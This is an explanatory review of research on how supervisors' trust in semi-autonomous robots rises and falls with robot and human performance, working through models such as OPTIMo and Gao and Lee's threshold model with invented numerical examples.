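# How Supervisors' Trust in Robots Changes with Robot and Human Performance

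## What it means to trust a robot one supervises

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a robot works by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. It lies between manual control, in which the person operates the robot throughout, and full automation, in which nobody has to intervene. Autopilots, process plants and teams of drones can all run this way. The robot does most of the work, but the supervisor must repeatedly decide whether to let it continue or step in. Her decision depends partly on her trust in the robot, which rises or falls as the robot does better or worse than she expected, or than she thinks she could have done herself. Psychologists and engineers have been measuring trust in machines since the 1980s, and they now use equations to describe how it changes.

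One example is the search task in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), in which 51 volunteers oversaw a simulated team of robots looking for 30 survivors in a square 50 km on a side. The robots move in a ring and use fuel at a constant rate. The supervisor's only control is a slider that sets the ring's radius between 1 and 10 km. A wide ring travels faster and covers more ground before the fuel runs out, but a narrow ring detects survivors better, because the robots can be surer of a find when more than one of them comes within 2 km of the survivor. Her screen shows the robots, their recent track, and the suspected and confirmed survivors. She can also earn points by doing two-digit subtractions as a side task. If she could also steer the robots by hand, which the volunteers could not, she could leave them alone, adjust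 them or override them at any moment.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means the supervisor's attitude that the robots will help her achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. The wording goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work on the subject cites. If the supervisor knew for certain that the robots would find all 30 people, or if she had nothing to lose when they failed, she would not need to trust them. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) write in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that certainty and control then take the place of trust.

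Reliance is the observable act of leaving the task to the robots. Its opposite is intervention, which covers both moving the slider and taking over. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may therefore trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

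Workload can break the link from the other side. A supervisor deep in her subtractions may leave the robots alone although she thinks little of them, simply because she has no attention to spare. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, give some idea of the size of the effect. Their 11 participants, all college students, watched a mobile robot arm collect items from grocery shelves while they used a mouse to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. When the robot set out to fetch an item, the participant could let it try or take over with a joystick. After 60 trials per person, the researchers fitted a formula for the probability that a participant relies on the robot. For items with an obstacle in the way it is

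$$P(\text{rely}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.20\,T + 0.40\,G - 2.7)}}$$

where $T$ is trust, on a scale of roughly 0 to 10, and $G$ is engagement in the ball task, also from 0 to 10, which they estimated from how well the participant tracked the ball. A trust of 3 with an engagement of 9 gives a probability of 82%. A trust of 7 with an engagement of 6 gives 75%. So the busier person relies on the robot more, with less than half the trust. Eleven students are a thin basis for exact coefficients, but the direction is the one Lee and See's scheme would lead one to expect.

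Conversely, a supervisor can trust the robot and still step in because a mistake would be too serious. In the same experiment, a successful pick earned the team 3 points, a failed one lost 4, and an interruption earned nothing. The robot had a 75% chance of success on the obstructed items, so leaving it alone earned an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, and a supervisor who knew those odds should have let it work. If a failure lost a hypothetical 20 points instead, leaving the robot alone would average 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 20 = −2.75 points, and she should interrupt even though her opinion of the robot has not changed. The experiment did not test this, because Mangalindan and Srivastava varied how hard the items were to reach but not the penalty for failure.

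A supervisor's reliance on a robot also depends on her self-confidence, her belief in her own ability to do the task by hand. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) cites Lee and Moray's classic finding that operators were more likely to rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. A supervisor who trusts the search robots may therefore still override them if she has more confidence in her own steering.

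Calibration is the match between a supervisor's trust and what the robot can do, and she can miss it by overtrust or by undertrust. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and risked losing their benefits. Lee and See also describe the *resolution* of trust, meaning how finely it distinguishes levels of capability. If the search robots go from finding nearly everyone to missing half, and the supervisor's trust drops by only a few points, her resolution is poor. Whether a rise in trust is good therefore depends on where trust stood before and on what the robots can do.

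### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so most ask people about it and the rest infer it. Bonnie Muir, one of the first to study trust in automation, developed a questionnaire that is still in use. In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave it to 30 people who took turns with a robot to stack ten blocks. Participants answered on seven-point scales after every block, and the researchers treated the average of each person's answers as that person's trust until the next block. Measured trust was lowest in the easiest of three conditions and highest in the hardest, in which participants worked from inverted video. The robot may have done well in the hardest condition, or may only have looked good beside a person who was struggling, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

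The Trust Perception Scale-HRI (for human-robot interaction) has a 14-item short version. Williams and colleagues gave this version to their volunteers before each search session and used the mean answer as the starting value of trust, leaving out items the volunteer marked as not applicable. Volunteers who marked every item that way started at 50%.

Questionnaires are an easy way to measure trust by asking people directly. But according to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021), participants may adjust their answers to what they think the experimenter wants, and people claim more trust in a robot than they show when something is really at risk. Most studies also give the questionnaire only once, at the end, which is a poor way to track trust because it changes from minute to minute.

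Williams and colleagues had the volunteers report during the search whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each report of a change moved the recorded value by 5 percentage points, and if 45 seconds went by without a report, the simulation paused. This method gives a running record of trust but interrupts the search. It also doesn't capture the size of each change, so mild disappointment and real alarm both count as 5 points unless the volunteer reports again. Because each value builds on the one before, a change that someone forgets to report leaves an error in the rest of the record.

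Researchers can instead infer trust from what people do. Rezaei Khavas sorts such measures into four kinds: how often a person intervenes in the robot's task, whether she picks the robot for a second task, how her behaviour changes around it, and whether she follows its advice. Counting interventions suits supervision best, since the supervisor produces the data by doing her job. But the researcher has to decide in advance that an intervention expresses distrust, and often it does not. The search supervisor may narrow the ring because she doubts the robots, or because she has noticed a cluster of suspected survivors and wants a closer look. A lack of intervention does not reliably show trust either, since a supervisor who never touches the slider could be content, busy or inattentive. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that two people can both decide to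 rely on a system when only one of them thinks it trustworthy, and their behaviour alone does not distinguish them. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) notes that when there is no interaction, there may be no behaviour to measure.

In Mangalindan and Srivastava's formula, the fitted probability of reliance for items with nothing in the way is about 99% whether trust is 3 or 7. Counting interventions on those trials would therefore reveal almost nothing about trust.

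Evidence from Xie and colleagues suggests that reported trust alone is not enough to predict what people decide. In their online survey, 400 people chose in each scenario between letting a simulated drone pick its destination and giving up 3 points to steer it themselves. Participants first saw how well the drone searched for targets, then made decisions about mapping and fire-fighting without seeing any results. Half believed they were dealing with a robot, and half believed another player was steering the drone. In the robot group, a statistical model that used only overall reported trust fitted the decisions much worse than one that also included how capable the participant thought the drone was, how much risk it seemed to take, and whether the participant liked risk too. The gap was 82 points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra terms, and analysts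 usually regard a gap of 10 as large. Risk-seeking participants were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought was risk-seeking, while cautious participants were less willing.

Trust did have some predictive value. When the researchers dropped the part of it that capability and risk-taking did not account for, the fit got worse by 37 points. Participants rated their trust after they had decided and, in the search task, after they had seen the outcome, so the ratings do not exactly capture their attitude when they decided. But they rated capability and risk-taking at the same moment, and those ratings still improved the fit. A simpler comparison in the same data also suggests that more trust does not necessarily mean more delegation. People who believed that a human was steering reported more trust than people who believed they had a robot, but the two groups did not differ significantly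 in how often they delegated.

Guo and colleagues used heart activity, skin conductance, muscle activity and the stability of the stacked blocks to classify participants' trust into three levels, and were right 81% of the time. They trained the method on answers to Muir's questionnaire, so at best it reproduces that questionnaire's measure of trust, including the measure's faults.

### The simplest model of changing trust

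Suppose that the measurements are good enough. The simplest rule for how trust changes from one step to the next is

$$\text{next trust} = \text{present trust} + \text{gain} \times \text{performance difference}$$

or, in symbols, $T[k+1] = T[k] + g\,D[k]$, where $k$ numbers the steps. The performance difference $D$ is the robots' performance minus a stated comparison, for now what the supervisor expected. The gain $g$ is the number of points by which her trust moves for one unit of difference.

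In the search robot example, each step lasts ten minutes. The supervisor starts with a trust of 50 out of 100, expects the robots to find three survivors in each step, and has a gain of 4. All the numbers, including those in the table, are invented.

| Step | Survivors found | Difference from expectation | Change in trust | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +2 | +8 | 58 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | +4 | 62 |
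| 3 | 0 | −3 | −12 | 50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In the fourth step, the robots find three people, and her trust does not change because she expected three. If she had expected two per step, the same twelve rescues would have left her trust at 66. Her trust depends as much on what she compares the robots' performance with as on the performance itself, and researchers do not all choose the same comparison.

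The form of the rule has some basis in theory. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) uses a framework in which new information changes a person's trust to the extent that it differs from what she expected. The paper also separates a person's general readiness to trust machines, her trust in a particular robot before she deals with it, and the trust she learns while dealing with it. The rule covers only the learning. The first two have to go into the starting value, so two supervisors who watch the same search can end up with very different levels of trust even if their gains are equal.

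The models that researchers fit to data add a few terms to the one-line rule. Williams and colleagues multiply present trust by a coefficient $A$ and add a constant drift, so their equation reduces to the rule when $A = 1$ and there is no drift. When they fitted all 51 volunteers together, $A$ came out at 1.00, as the rule assumes, but the fit also included an upward drift, which the rule leaves out. Mangalindan and Srivastava, whose inputs are events such as a success or a failure, got a coefficient of 0.92. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a step in Mangalindan and Srivastava's model is a whole trial, and the steps of Williams and colleagues are far shorter. A coefficient below 1 makes older events count for less. At 0.92, an event ten trials back has about 43% of the influence of the latest one. With a coefficient of 1, every event keeps its full influence, so the supervisor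 in the table would finish at 50 whatever the order of the good and bad steps.

The one-line rule has no upper limit either. After thirteen steps in a row with one more survivor than expected, her trust would rise from 50 to 102, so modellers have to stop trust at the ends of the scale. These limits are separate from any that a designer may want to keep trust within. The rule also uses the same gain for good and bad surprises, so one success exactly cancels one failure of the same size.

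## Robot performance measured against its record and against expectations

The one-line rule does not specify which performance difference to use. Trust could respond to the level of the robots' performance, to its change since the last step, or to its difference from what the supervisor expected. The choice hardly matters when a good robot suddenly breaks down, because trust falls under all three, but it can determine whether modelled trust rises or falls when performance is uneven.

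In another invented example, the search robots find 0, 8, 7, 1 and 3 survivors in five successive ten-minute steps. Trust stays constant when they find two survivors in a step, and the supervisor expects each step to match the average of those she has already seen.

| Step | Survivors found | Level (found minus 2) | Change since last step | Expected | Found minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
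| 1 | 0 | −2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | +6 | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| 3 | 7 | +5 | −1 | 4 | +3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −6 | 5 | −4 |
| 5 | 3 | +1 | +2 | 4 | −1 |

With a positive gain, trust rises when the sign is positive and falls when it is negative. In step 3 the robots find seven people, which is well above the neutral level and the four the supervisor expected, but one fewer than the time before. Trust therefore rises in a model that uses level or expectation and falls in one that uses change. In step 5, after a period of poor performance, the robots find three people. This is above the neutral level and more than the time before, so trust rises in a model that uses level or change, but it falls in one that uses expectation because she expected four.

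In symbols, with $p_k$ for performance in step $k$, $c$ for the fixed neutral level and $e_k$ for what she expected:

$$\text{level: } D_k = p_k - c \qquad \text{change: } D_k = p_k - p_{k-1} \qquad \text{expectation: } D_k = p_k - e_k$$

If a supervisor expects each step to repeat the one before, then $e_k = p_{k-1}$, and comparing performance with her expectation is the same as measuring change. If her expectation never moves, the comparison is the same as measuring level with a different neutral point. Over a long period, changes add up to the last result minus the first, which is +3 from step 2 to step 5. A robot that works equally well all day therefore adds nothing to trust through change, but it adds something at every step through level.

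### Level and change in OPTIMo

Xu and Dudek (2015), in *OPTIMo*, put level and change into one model. The name stands for Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, and Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full version. Its central equation is

$$\mu_k = t_{k-1} + \omega_b + \omega_p\,p_k + \omega_d\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$$

Here $t_{k-1}$ is trust at the previous step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_k$ is the robot's performance, also from 0 to 1. The weight $\omega_p$ belongs to the level, $\omega_d$ to the change, and $\omega_b$ is a constant drift. Xu fits all of them separately for each supervisor. The result, $\mu_k$, is the centre of a bell curve that covers the plausible new values of trust and stops at 0 and 1. (The thesis defines $p_k$ as the share of camera frames in which the robot failed, but Xu's reading of the weights only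 works if 1 means success.)

For one participant, with steps of three seconds, the weights were −0.0089 for the drift, 0.0153 for the level and 0.0029 for the change. While the robot works faultlessly, each step adds 0.0153 − 0.0089 = 0.0064 to trust. The first failed step subtracts 0.0118, and each failed step after that subtracts 0.0089. The change term matters only in the step where performance changes, and its effect there is small. The neutral level, the steady performance that would leave this person's trust unchanged, is 0.0089/0.0153, or about 58%.

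At 0.0064 per step, trust would climb from 0.5 to 1 in just under four minutes of faultless work, and the equation does not slow the climb before it reaches 1. Yet one would expect the thousandth good step to impress a supervisor less than the tenth. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) makes a related criticism of dynamic Bayesian networks, which include OPTIMo, that they lack a mathematical account of how trust stabilises as a person keeps working with the same robot. The paper instead uses a beta distribution, in which $\alpha$ is a running total for successes, $\beta$ is one for failures, and trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If each success adds 1 to $\alpha$, a success raises trust from 50% to 67% when both totals are 1, but only to 50.5% when both are 50.

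OPTIMo also uses the supervisor's actions and reports to estimate her trust. Because trust cannot be observed directly, the model assigns a probability to each of 300 possible trust values, all equally likely at the start. In each step, it first shifts and spreads these probabilities using the equation. It then reweights each value by how well that value fits what the supervisor just did: whether she took over, whether she pressed a button to report that her trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and, occasionally, how she rated her trust on a scale.

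An intervention can change the trust estimate a lot. For the same participant, if trust has not just changed and there is no outside reason to intervene, the fitted probability of an intervention is 99.6% at a trust of 0.8 and practically zero at 0.9. An intervention in these circumstances would therefore rule out most of the high trust values. But the model predicted this participant's interventions correctly in only 72% of the test steps, which suggests that the fitted probabilities are too close to 0 and 100%.

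Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 robotics researchers, most of them graduate students, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths and coastlines. They could take over with a gamepad, and a prompt encouraged them to report changes in trust every five to ten seconds. They also rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. Xu fitted the model to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict the ratings from the other five. The typical error was 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale with three-second time steps, and 0.12 with time steps as long as a session.

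Those are good predictions, but they are weak evidence that level and change are the right inputs. Xu also fitted each person's ratings with a simpler regression that used only the robot's failure rate in the current and the previous step. These two numbers carry the same information as level and change, because

$$\omega_p\,p_k + \omega_d\,(p_k - p_{k-1}) = (\omega_p + \omega_d)\,p_k - \omega_d\,p_{k-1}$$

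and the regression's average error was 0.32. Five ratings per person are very few to fit anything to, and the errors varied widely from one participant to another. Still, the gap suggests that much of OPTIMo's accuracy comes from the interventions and the button presses. An analysis of the same sessions points the same way: trust ratings were strongly related to how often people intervened, and only weakly to how often the robot failed ($p = 0.08$). And simply adding up each person's button presses gave a significant correlation with the ratings for 38% of participants, against 33% for OPTIMo.

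### What the supervisor expected

Xu justifies the change term partly by noting that several participants said their trust changed "when the robot did something unpredictable". That remark fits at least as well with the idea that trust depends on what the supervisor expected. If a drone follows an easy highway and then loses a blurred forest path, its performance has changed, but a supervisor who saw the path coming may not be surprised. OPTIMo has no term for what the supervisor expected, or for how well she could have steered the drone herself.

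Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, use a model in which present trust itself serves as the standard of comparison:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + \gamma\,(E_k - T_k)$$

where $E_k$ is the quality of the latest experience, from 0 to 1, and they set $\gamma$ to 0.25. An experience of 0.7 raises the trust of someone who stands at 0.5 to 0.55, and lowers the trust of someone who stands at 0.9 to 0.85. The same robot has pleased one person and disappointed the other. If the experience stays at 0.7, both of them end up at 0.7, so trust settles without having to hit the top of the scale.

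They tried the model on 45 people who played a bluffing card game over four sessions with advice from NAO, a small humanoid robot. Questionnaire trust and the session number together accounted for 75% of the variation in the model's scores. The model may not handle expectations properly, though. Its formula for $E_k$ counts an override as an expected failure and subtracts the average gap between expected and actual failures, ignoring the gap's sign. So if a player overrides the robot and then finds that its advice was good, the model treats her experience as worse, even though the robot did better than she expected.

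Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024) also model trust using the difference between expected and observed performance in *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*. In their simulations, teams of up to ten humans and ten robots completed more tasks, and did so faster, when this model helped allocate the work. These results support using the model to allocate tasks, but they do not show that real people's trust follows it.

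### The 2025 measure: recent finds against half the average

Williams and colleagues needed a measure of expectation for their search task, but they did not ask the volunteers what they expected. They estimated it from the robots' record. Their performance measure is

$$P[k] = \frac{S[k]-S[k-n]}{n} - \frac{S[k]}{2k}$$

where $S[k]$ is the share of the 30 survivors found by step $k$, and $n$ is the length of a memory window. The first term is the recent rate of finds. The second stands for the supervisor's expectation. The idea comes from a theory of emotion in which people judge an agent by its recent performance relative to what they expected of it. Williams and colleagues put the reference level $P^*$, at which their model switches between its responses to poor and to good performance, at zero.

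They describe the second term as the long-term average rate, but the average is $S[k]/k$, and the 2 in the denominator halves it. Suppose that the robots find survivors at a steady rate $r$, so that $S[k] = rk$. Then

$$P = \frac{rk - r(k-n)}{n} - \frac{rk}{2k} = r - \frac{r}{2} = \frac{r}{2}$$

Steady work therefore always counts as better than expected, and $P$ turns negative only when the recent rate falls below half the average. If the robots have found 12 people in ten minutes, the average is 1.2 per minute and the expectation is 0.6. Two finds in the last two minutes give a recent rate of 1.0 and a $P$ of +0.4, even though the robots have slowed down. One find in those two minutes would give a $P$ of −0.1.

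The recent rate minus half the average equals half the recent rate plus half the difference between the recent rate and the average. The measure therefore gives equal weight to the robot's recent rate and to how that rate compares with its record. When a robot keeps up its usual pace, the difference is zero, but the recent rate itself continues to push trust upwards.

Halving the full average allows for finds becoming rarer during a search as fewer survivors remain. If each remaining survivor has the same chance of being found in any minute, the recent rate is below the full average from the beginning, so without the 2, $P$ would be negative throughout a normal search. With the 2 and a short window, $P$ stays positive until the robots have found about 72% of the survivors, or 21 of the 30.

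The expectation also falls when the robots fail. If they find nobody after those first 12 people, then $P$, once the window is empty, is −0.4 survivors per minute at the fifteenth minute and −0.3 at the twentieth. Each empty minute counts for less than the one before. This is plausible for a supervisor who gets used to failure, but less so for one who gets angrier. The formula also gives every supervisor the same expectation for the same search, whether she started out hopeful or sceptical, although Rezaei Khavas lists people's initial expectations among the factors that affect trust.

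### The memory window

The window length $n$ determines how much of the past counts as recent. Suppose robots find exactly one survivor every minute and the expectation is 0.5 per minute. A 120-second window always contains two finds, so the recent rate is 1 per minute and $P$ stays at +0.5. A 30-second window contains one find half of the time and none the other half, so the recent rate alternates between 2 and 0 per minute, and $P$ alternates between +1.5 and −0.5. Its average is still +0.5, but the same finds now appear to alternate between good and bad performance. These swings largely cancel if a model has the same gain for good and bad performance, but not if the gain for bad performance is larger.

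Williams and colleagues tried ten windows between 5 and 120 seconds and kept the one with the smallest error on the data used for fitting. The best window was 120 seconds for the volunteer they call participant 23 and 30 seconds for all 51 volunteers together. The fitted gain for poor performance was 66.2 for participant 23 and 13.6 for the whole group. A single find produces a spike four times as high in the 30-second window as in the 120-second window, so a smaller gain is enough to move trust by the same amount. The difference in gains therefore doesn't mean that participant 23 was five times as sensitive as the group. The window doesn't explain every difference, since participant 3 had the same best window as the group but different coefficients.

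The best window is the setting that made the predictions fit, not a measure of how long a person's memory lasts. Williams and colleagues tried windows of up to 120 seconds, so a longer one might have suited participant 23 better. Xu found that the best time scale depends on what one wants to predict. Steps of up to 150 seconds gave the best predictions of trust ratings, while predictions of interventions and button presses got slightly worse as the steps grew from one second to between 10 and 20. Xu's explanation is that people rate the whole experience but intervene in response to a particular event.

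### Actual and perceived performance

All of these formulas use the performance that a computer recorded, but a supervisor can only react to what she notices. In the search task, her screen does not show the people the robots missed, so a stretch with no finds looks the same whether the robots missed someone or no one was there.

When performance is hard to see, people may judge robots by something other than performance. In *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) studied operators who remotely controlled a swarm of robots in a search mission. The operators tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics because they could not clearly perceive how well it was doing the task. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) reports a different result from 20 trials with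 a swarm that ran an automated cloakroom. The robots moved either in a grid or in a looser, adaptive pattern, with performance controlled across the two conditions. Performance and reliability drove trust, while the style of motion affected only how predictable the swarm seemed. The two results are compatible if cloakroom users could easily tell whether the swarm was doing its job, which seems likely. However, 20 trials are not many, and neither study compared tasks where performance was easy to see with tasks where it was hard to see.

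OPTIMo has a version of the same problem. Its $p_k$ is the robot's own estimate of its performance, and the robot registers a failure only when it cannot find a boundary to follow. A drone that follows the wrong road therefore gets a perfect score, even when its supervisor can see the mistake. The performance term would then raise the estimate of her trust, and only her intervening or pressing the "trust lost" button could lower it.

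## Robot performance measured against the supervisor's own

A supervisor who can take the controls has one more standard for judging the robots: how well she would do the job herself. Suppose that the search robots improve from three survivors per step to five. They have beaten their record, and probably her expectation too. But if she thinks that she would have found seven by steering them herself, she has a reason to step in. The performance difference is now

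$$D_k = p_k - h_k$$

where $h_k$ is what she would have achieved by hand, and here it is 5 − 7 = −2. She can rarely check $h_k$, because while the robots are searching nobody finds out how many people she would have found. She has to go by her self-confidence instead. Most researchers think that this comparison affects whether she lets the robots work. They disagree about whether it also affects how much she trusts them.

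### Trust minus self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that reliance follows trust minus self-confidence. Their operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, which they could also replace by manual control, and rated their trust and self-confidence after each trial. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the equation that Lee and Moray published in 1994. In slightly different symbols, it is

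$$A_t = \varphi\,A_{t-1} + a_1\,(T_t - C_t) + a_2\,b + \text{noise}$$

Here $A_t$ is the share of trial $t$ that the operator spends on automatic control, $T_t$ is trust, $C_t$ is self-confidence, and $b$ is the operator's leaning towards manual operation.

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the plant. In the second, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The model still described the operators' choices when Lee repeated the experiment with different faults. The operators' personal leanings, $b$, also matched their general attitudes towards automation, which suggests that $b$ is more than a fitting parameter.

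The difference between trust and self-confidence accounts for only part of the 60.9% to 86.5%. The equation also includes how much the operator used the automation in the previous trial, and people who stick with what they did last time are easy to predict whatever their attitudes. Subtracting self-confidence from trust is also a strong assumption, since it treats an operator with a trust of 90 and a self-confidence of 80 the same as one with 30 and 20. Williams, Yuh and Jain cite two studies that don't fit this approach. In one, people detecting signals relied on a system they trusted less than themselves. In the other, operators with high trust and high self-confidence tended to prefer more automation.

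The equation is also linear, so each additional point of trust adds the same amount of automatic control, but real operators tend to spend a whole trial on either automatic or manual control.

### A threshold for switching

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) explain this pattern with a threshold. In decision field theory, a person's preference drifts between two options as she considers their consequences, and she acts once the preference is strong enough. Gao and Lee extended the theory to an operator who faces the same choice repeatedly, and whose latest choice affects what she sees next.

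Their operator holds one belief about the machine's capability, $R_n$, and another about her own, $H_n$. Each belief feeds a separate attitude:

$$T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,R_n \qquad C_n = (1-s)\,C_{n-1} + s\,H_n$$

The model adds a random fluctuation to trust and self-confidence at every step. The constant $s$ sets how fast these attitudes follow beliefs. Gao and Lee set it to 0.5, a value taken from earlier work by Lee and Moray. Preference is trust minus self-confidence, $T_n - C_n$. An operator using automatic control takes over only when her preference falls below $-\theta$, and she returns to automatic control only when it rises above $+\theta$.

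Gao and Lee set $\theta$ to 0.27. If an operator's trust is 0.7 and her self-confidence is 0.5, her preference is 0.2, which lies between the two thresholds, so she keeps whichever mode of control she is already using. If she is working by hand, she continues by hand even though she trusts the machine more than herself. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore make opposite choices if one starts with the machine in control and the other starts by hand.

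The data came from an experiment by See, Lee's co-author on the 2004 review. Over three days, 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials, trying to make as much juice as possible without burning or recycling any. Faults affected the automatic controls in some trials and the manual controls in others, and grew larger over ten trials. In half the conditions, people heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and in the other half they heard meaningless noise. Gao and Lee's simulation of 100 operators accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance, depending on the condition.

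The threshold was essential to that fit. In one condition, the chosen settings gave a fit of 79%. A threshold of zero made the simulated operators flip back and forth within trials, and the fit dropped to 6%. With a threshold of 0.7, they never changed their first decision, and it dropped to 4%. But Gao and Lee chose the settings using the same data they used to judge the fit, and they acknowledge that the model needs testing on other tasks. The results are good evidence that operators resist switching, but weaker evidence for 0.27 or any other particular value.

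In the simulations, the probability of automatic control follows an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{automatic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5.13\,(T-C+0.09)}}$$

When trust and self-confidence are equal, this gives 61%, because the simulated operators start with a bias towards the automation. The figure rises to 88% when trust is 0.3 higher than self-confidence, and falls to 25% when it is 0.3 lower.

### When both performances change

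Gao and Lee's equations can separate changes in trust from changes in reliance. In the following invented example, the search robots and the supervisor both start with a capability of 0.6, and each then gains or loses 0.3. The example ignores random fluctuations and assumes that she can see both performances clearly and that her attitudes have had time to settle.

| Robots | Supervisor | Trust | Self-confidence | Preference | If the robots have control | If she has control |
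|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Leaves them working | Keeps steering |
| Better | Worse | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 | Leaves them working | Hands over |
| Worse | Better | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | Takes over | Keeps steering |
| Worse | Worse | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Leaves them working | Keeps steering |
| Unchanged | Worse | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 | Leaves them working | Hands over |

When the robots' performance and the supervisor's own both improve or both decline, her behaviour doesn't change, although her trust is three times as high in one case as in the other. A supervisor who leaves bad robots alone may do so because she thinks she would do no better.

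People's trust in a robot and in themselves rose together in a small experiment by Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), reported in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*. Participants drove a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back. The robot could also navigate by itself, and in one group of ten people, either the person or the robot could switch between the two modes. Over five runs, that group's trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, and their trust in themselves rose from 3.75 to 4.5. The gap between the two roughly halved, from 0.85 to 0.4.

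If reliance followed that lead, people with a larger lead should have left more of the driving to the robot. Chiou and colleagues found no significant correlation between either rating and the share of time they spent in autonomous navigation, which averaged 77% in this group. But with ten people, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and most ratings of the robot were already near the top of the scale, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

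In the last row of the table, the supervisor gets tired and the robots work as before. In Gao and Lee's model, her trust stays at 0.6, because the equation for trust doesn't include her own ability. Only her self-confidence falls. If she is steering, her preference for the robots climbs from 0 to 0.15, 0.23, 0.26 and then 0.28. She hands over to the robots in the fourth step, so her reliance on them rises even though her trust hasn't changed.

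That result depends on her noticing the decline. Gao and Lee distinguish controllers whose performance an operator can always see from those whose performance she can see only while they are in use. See's operators could observe their own manual control only by taking over. When an operator has no new information about a controller, her belief about it drifts back towards her initial belief. A tired supervisor who has been watching the robots for an hour would therefore be as confident in her steering as when she was fresh. Her reliance on the robots would not change either, and if they then failed, she would take over with more confidence than her steering warranted. People sometimes notice that they are tired without steering badly first, but the model does not account for this.

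A supervisor's trust in the robots might rise when her own performance falls, if she judges them by comparison with herself. The block-stacking experiment by Guo and colleagues raised this possibility, since trust was highest when people had to work from inverted video. A drone-control model that Saeidi and Wang published in 2015 subtracts weighted human performance from weighted robot performance, so the result rises when the human performs worse. But the result represents trust minus self-confidence as a single quantity, so it cannot show which of the two has changed.

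The manual faults in See's experiment come closest to a test, because they made manual control worse without affecting the automation. For one condition, Gao and Lee's model correlated with the average ratings of six operators at 0.90 for trust and 0.86 for self-confidence. Manual faults don't affect trust in the model, so the match suggests that they had little effect on the operators' trust either. However, the operators also encountered automation faults, which probably account for much of the correlation. Manual faults also differ from an operator's own tiredness, because she can blame them on the equipment. The operators' self-confidence dropped slightly during manual faults and rose much more when they ran the plant by hand while the automation was failing.

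### Trust and self-confidence as a coupled pair

Gao and Lee update trust and self-confidence separately and combine them only in the preference. Williams, Yuh and Jain let each attitude affect how the other changes. They recruited 367 people online and dropped 27 who seemed not to be trying, leaving 340. Each played ten rounds of a game, using the mouse to steer a penguin past six obstacles as fast as possible. Before every round they chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", and afterwards they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

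The assistant only multiplied the player's mouse input by a fixed factor between 0.7 and 1.5. A factor below 1 helped people who overreacted and hindered people who were already playing well. The factor changed after five rounds to give players a reason to change how much they trusted the assistant.

In the model, each player is in one of four hidden states, which combine high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. The probability of moving to another state depends on whether collisions and playing time went up or down and on how strongly the assistant scaled the input. The probability that the player turns the assistant on also depends on the state. With high self-confidence, it was 10% when trust was low and 89% when trust was high. With low self-confidence, it was about 50% at either level of trust.

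If reliance followed trust minus self-confidence, players with high trust and low self-confidence should have relied on the assistant most. They relied on it half the time, while players with high trust and high self-confidence relied on it much more often. The researchers scored each prediction method by the chance that it ranks a round with the assistant on above a round with it off, so guessing scores 0.5. The coupled model scored 0.72, and trust minus self-confidence scored 0.58.

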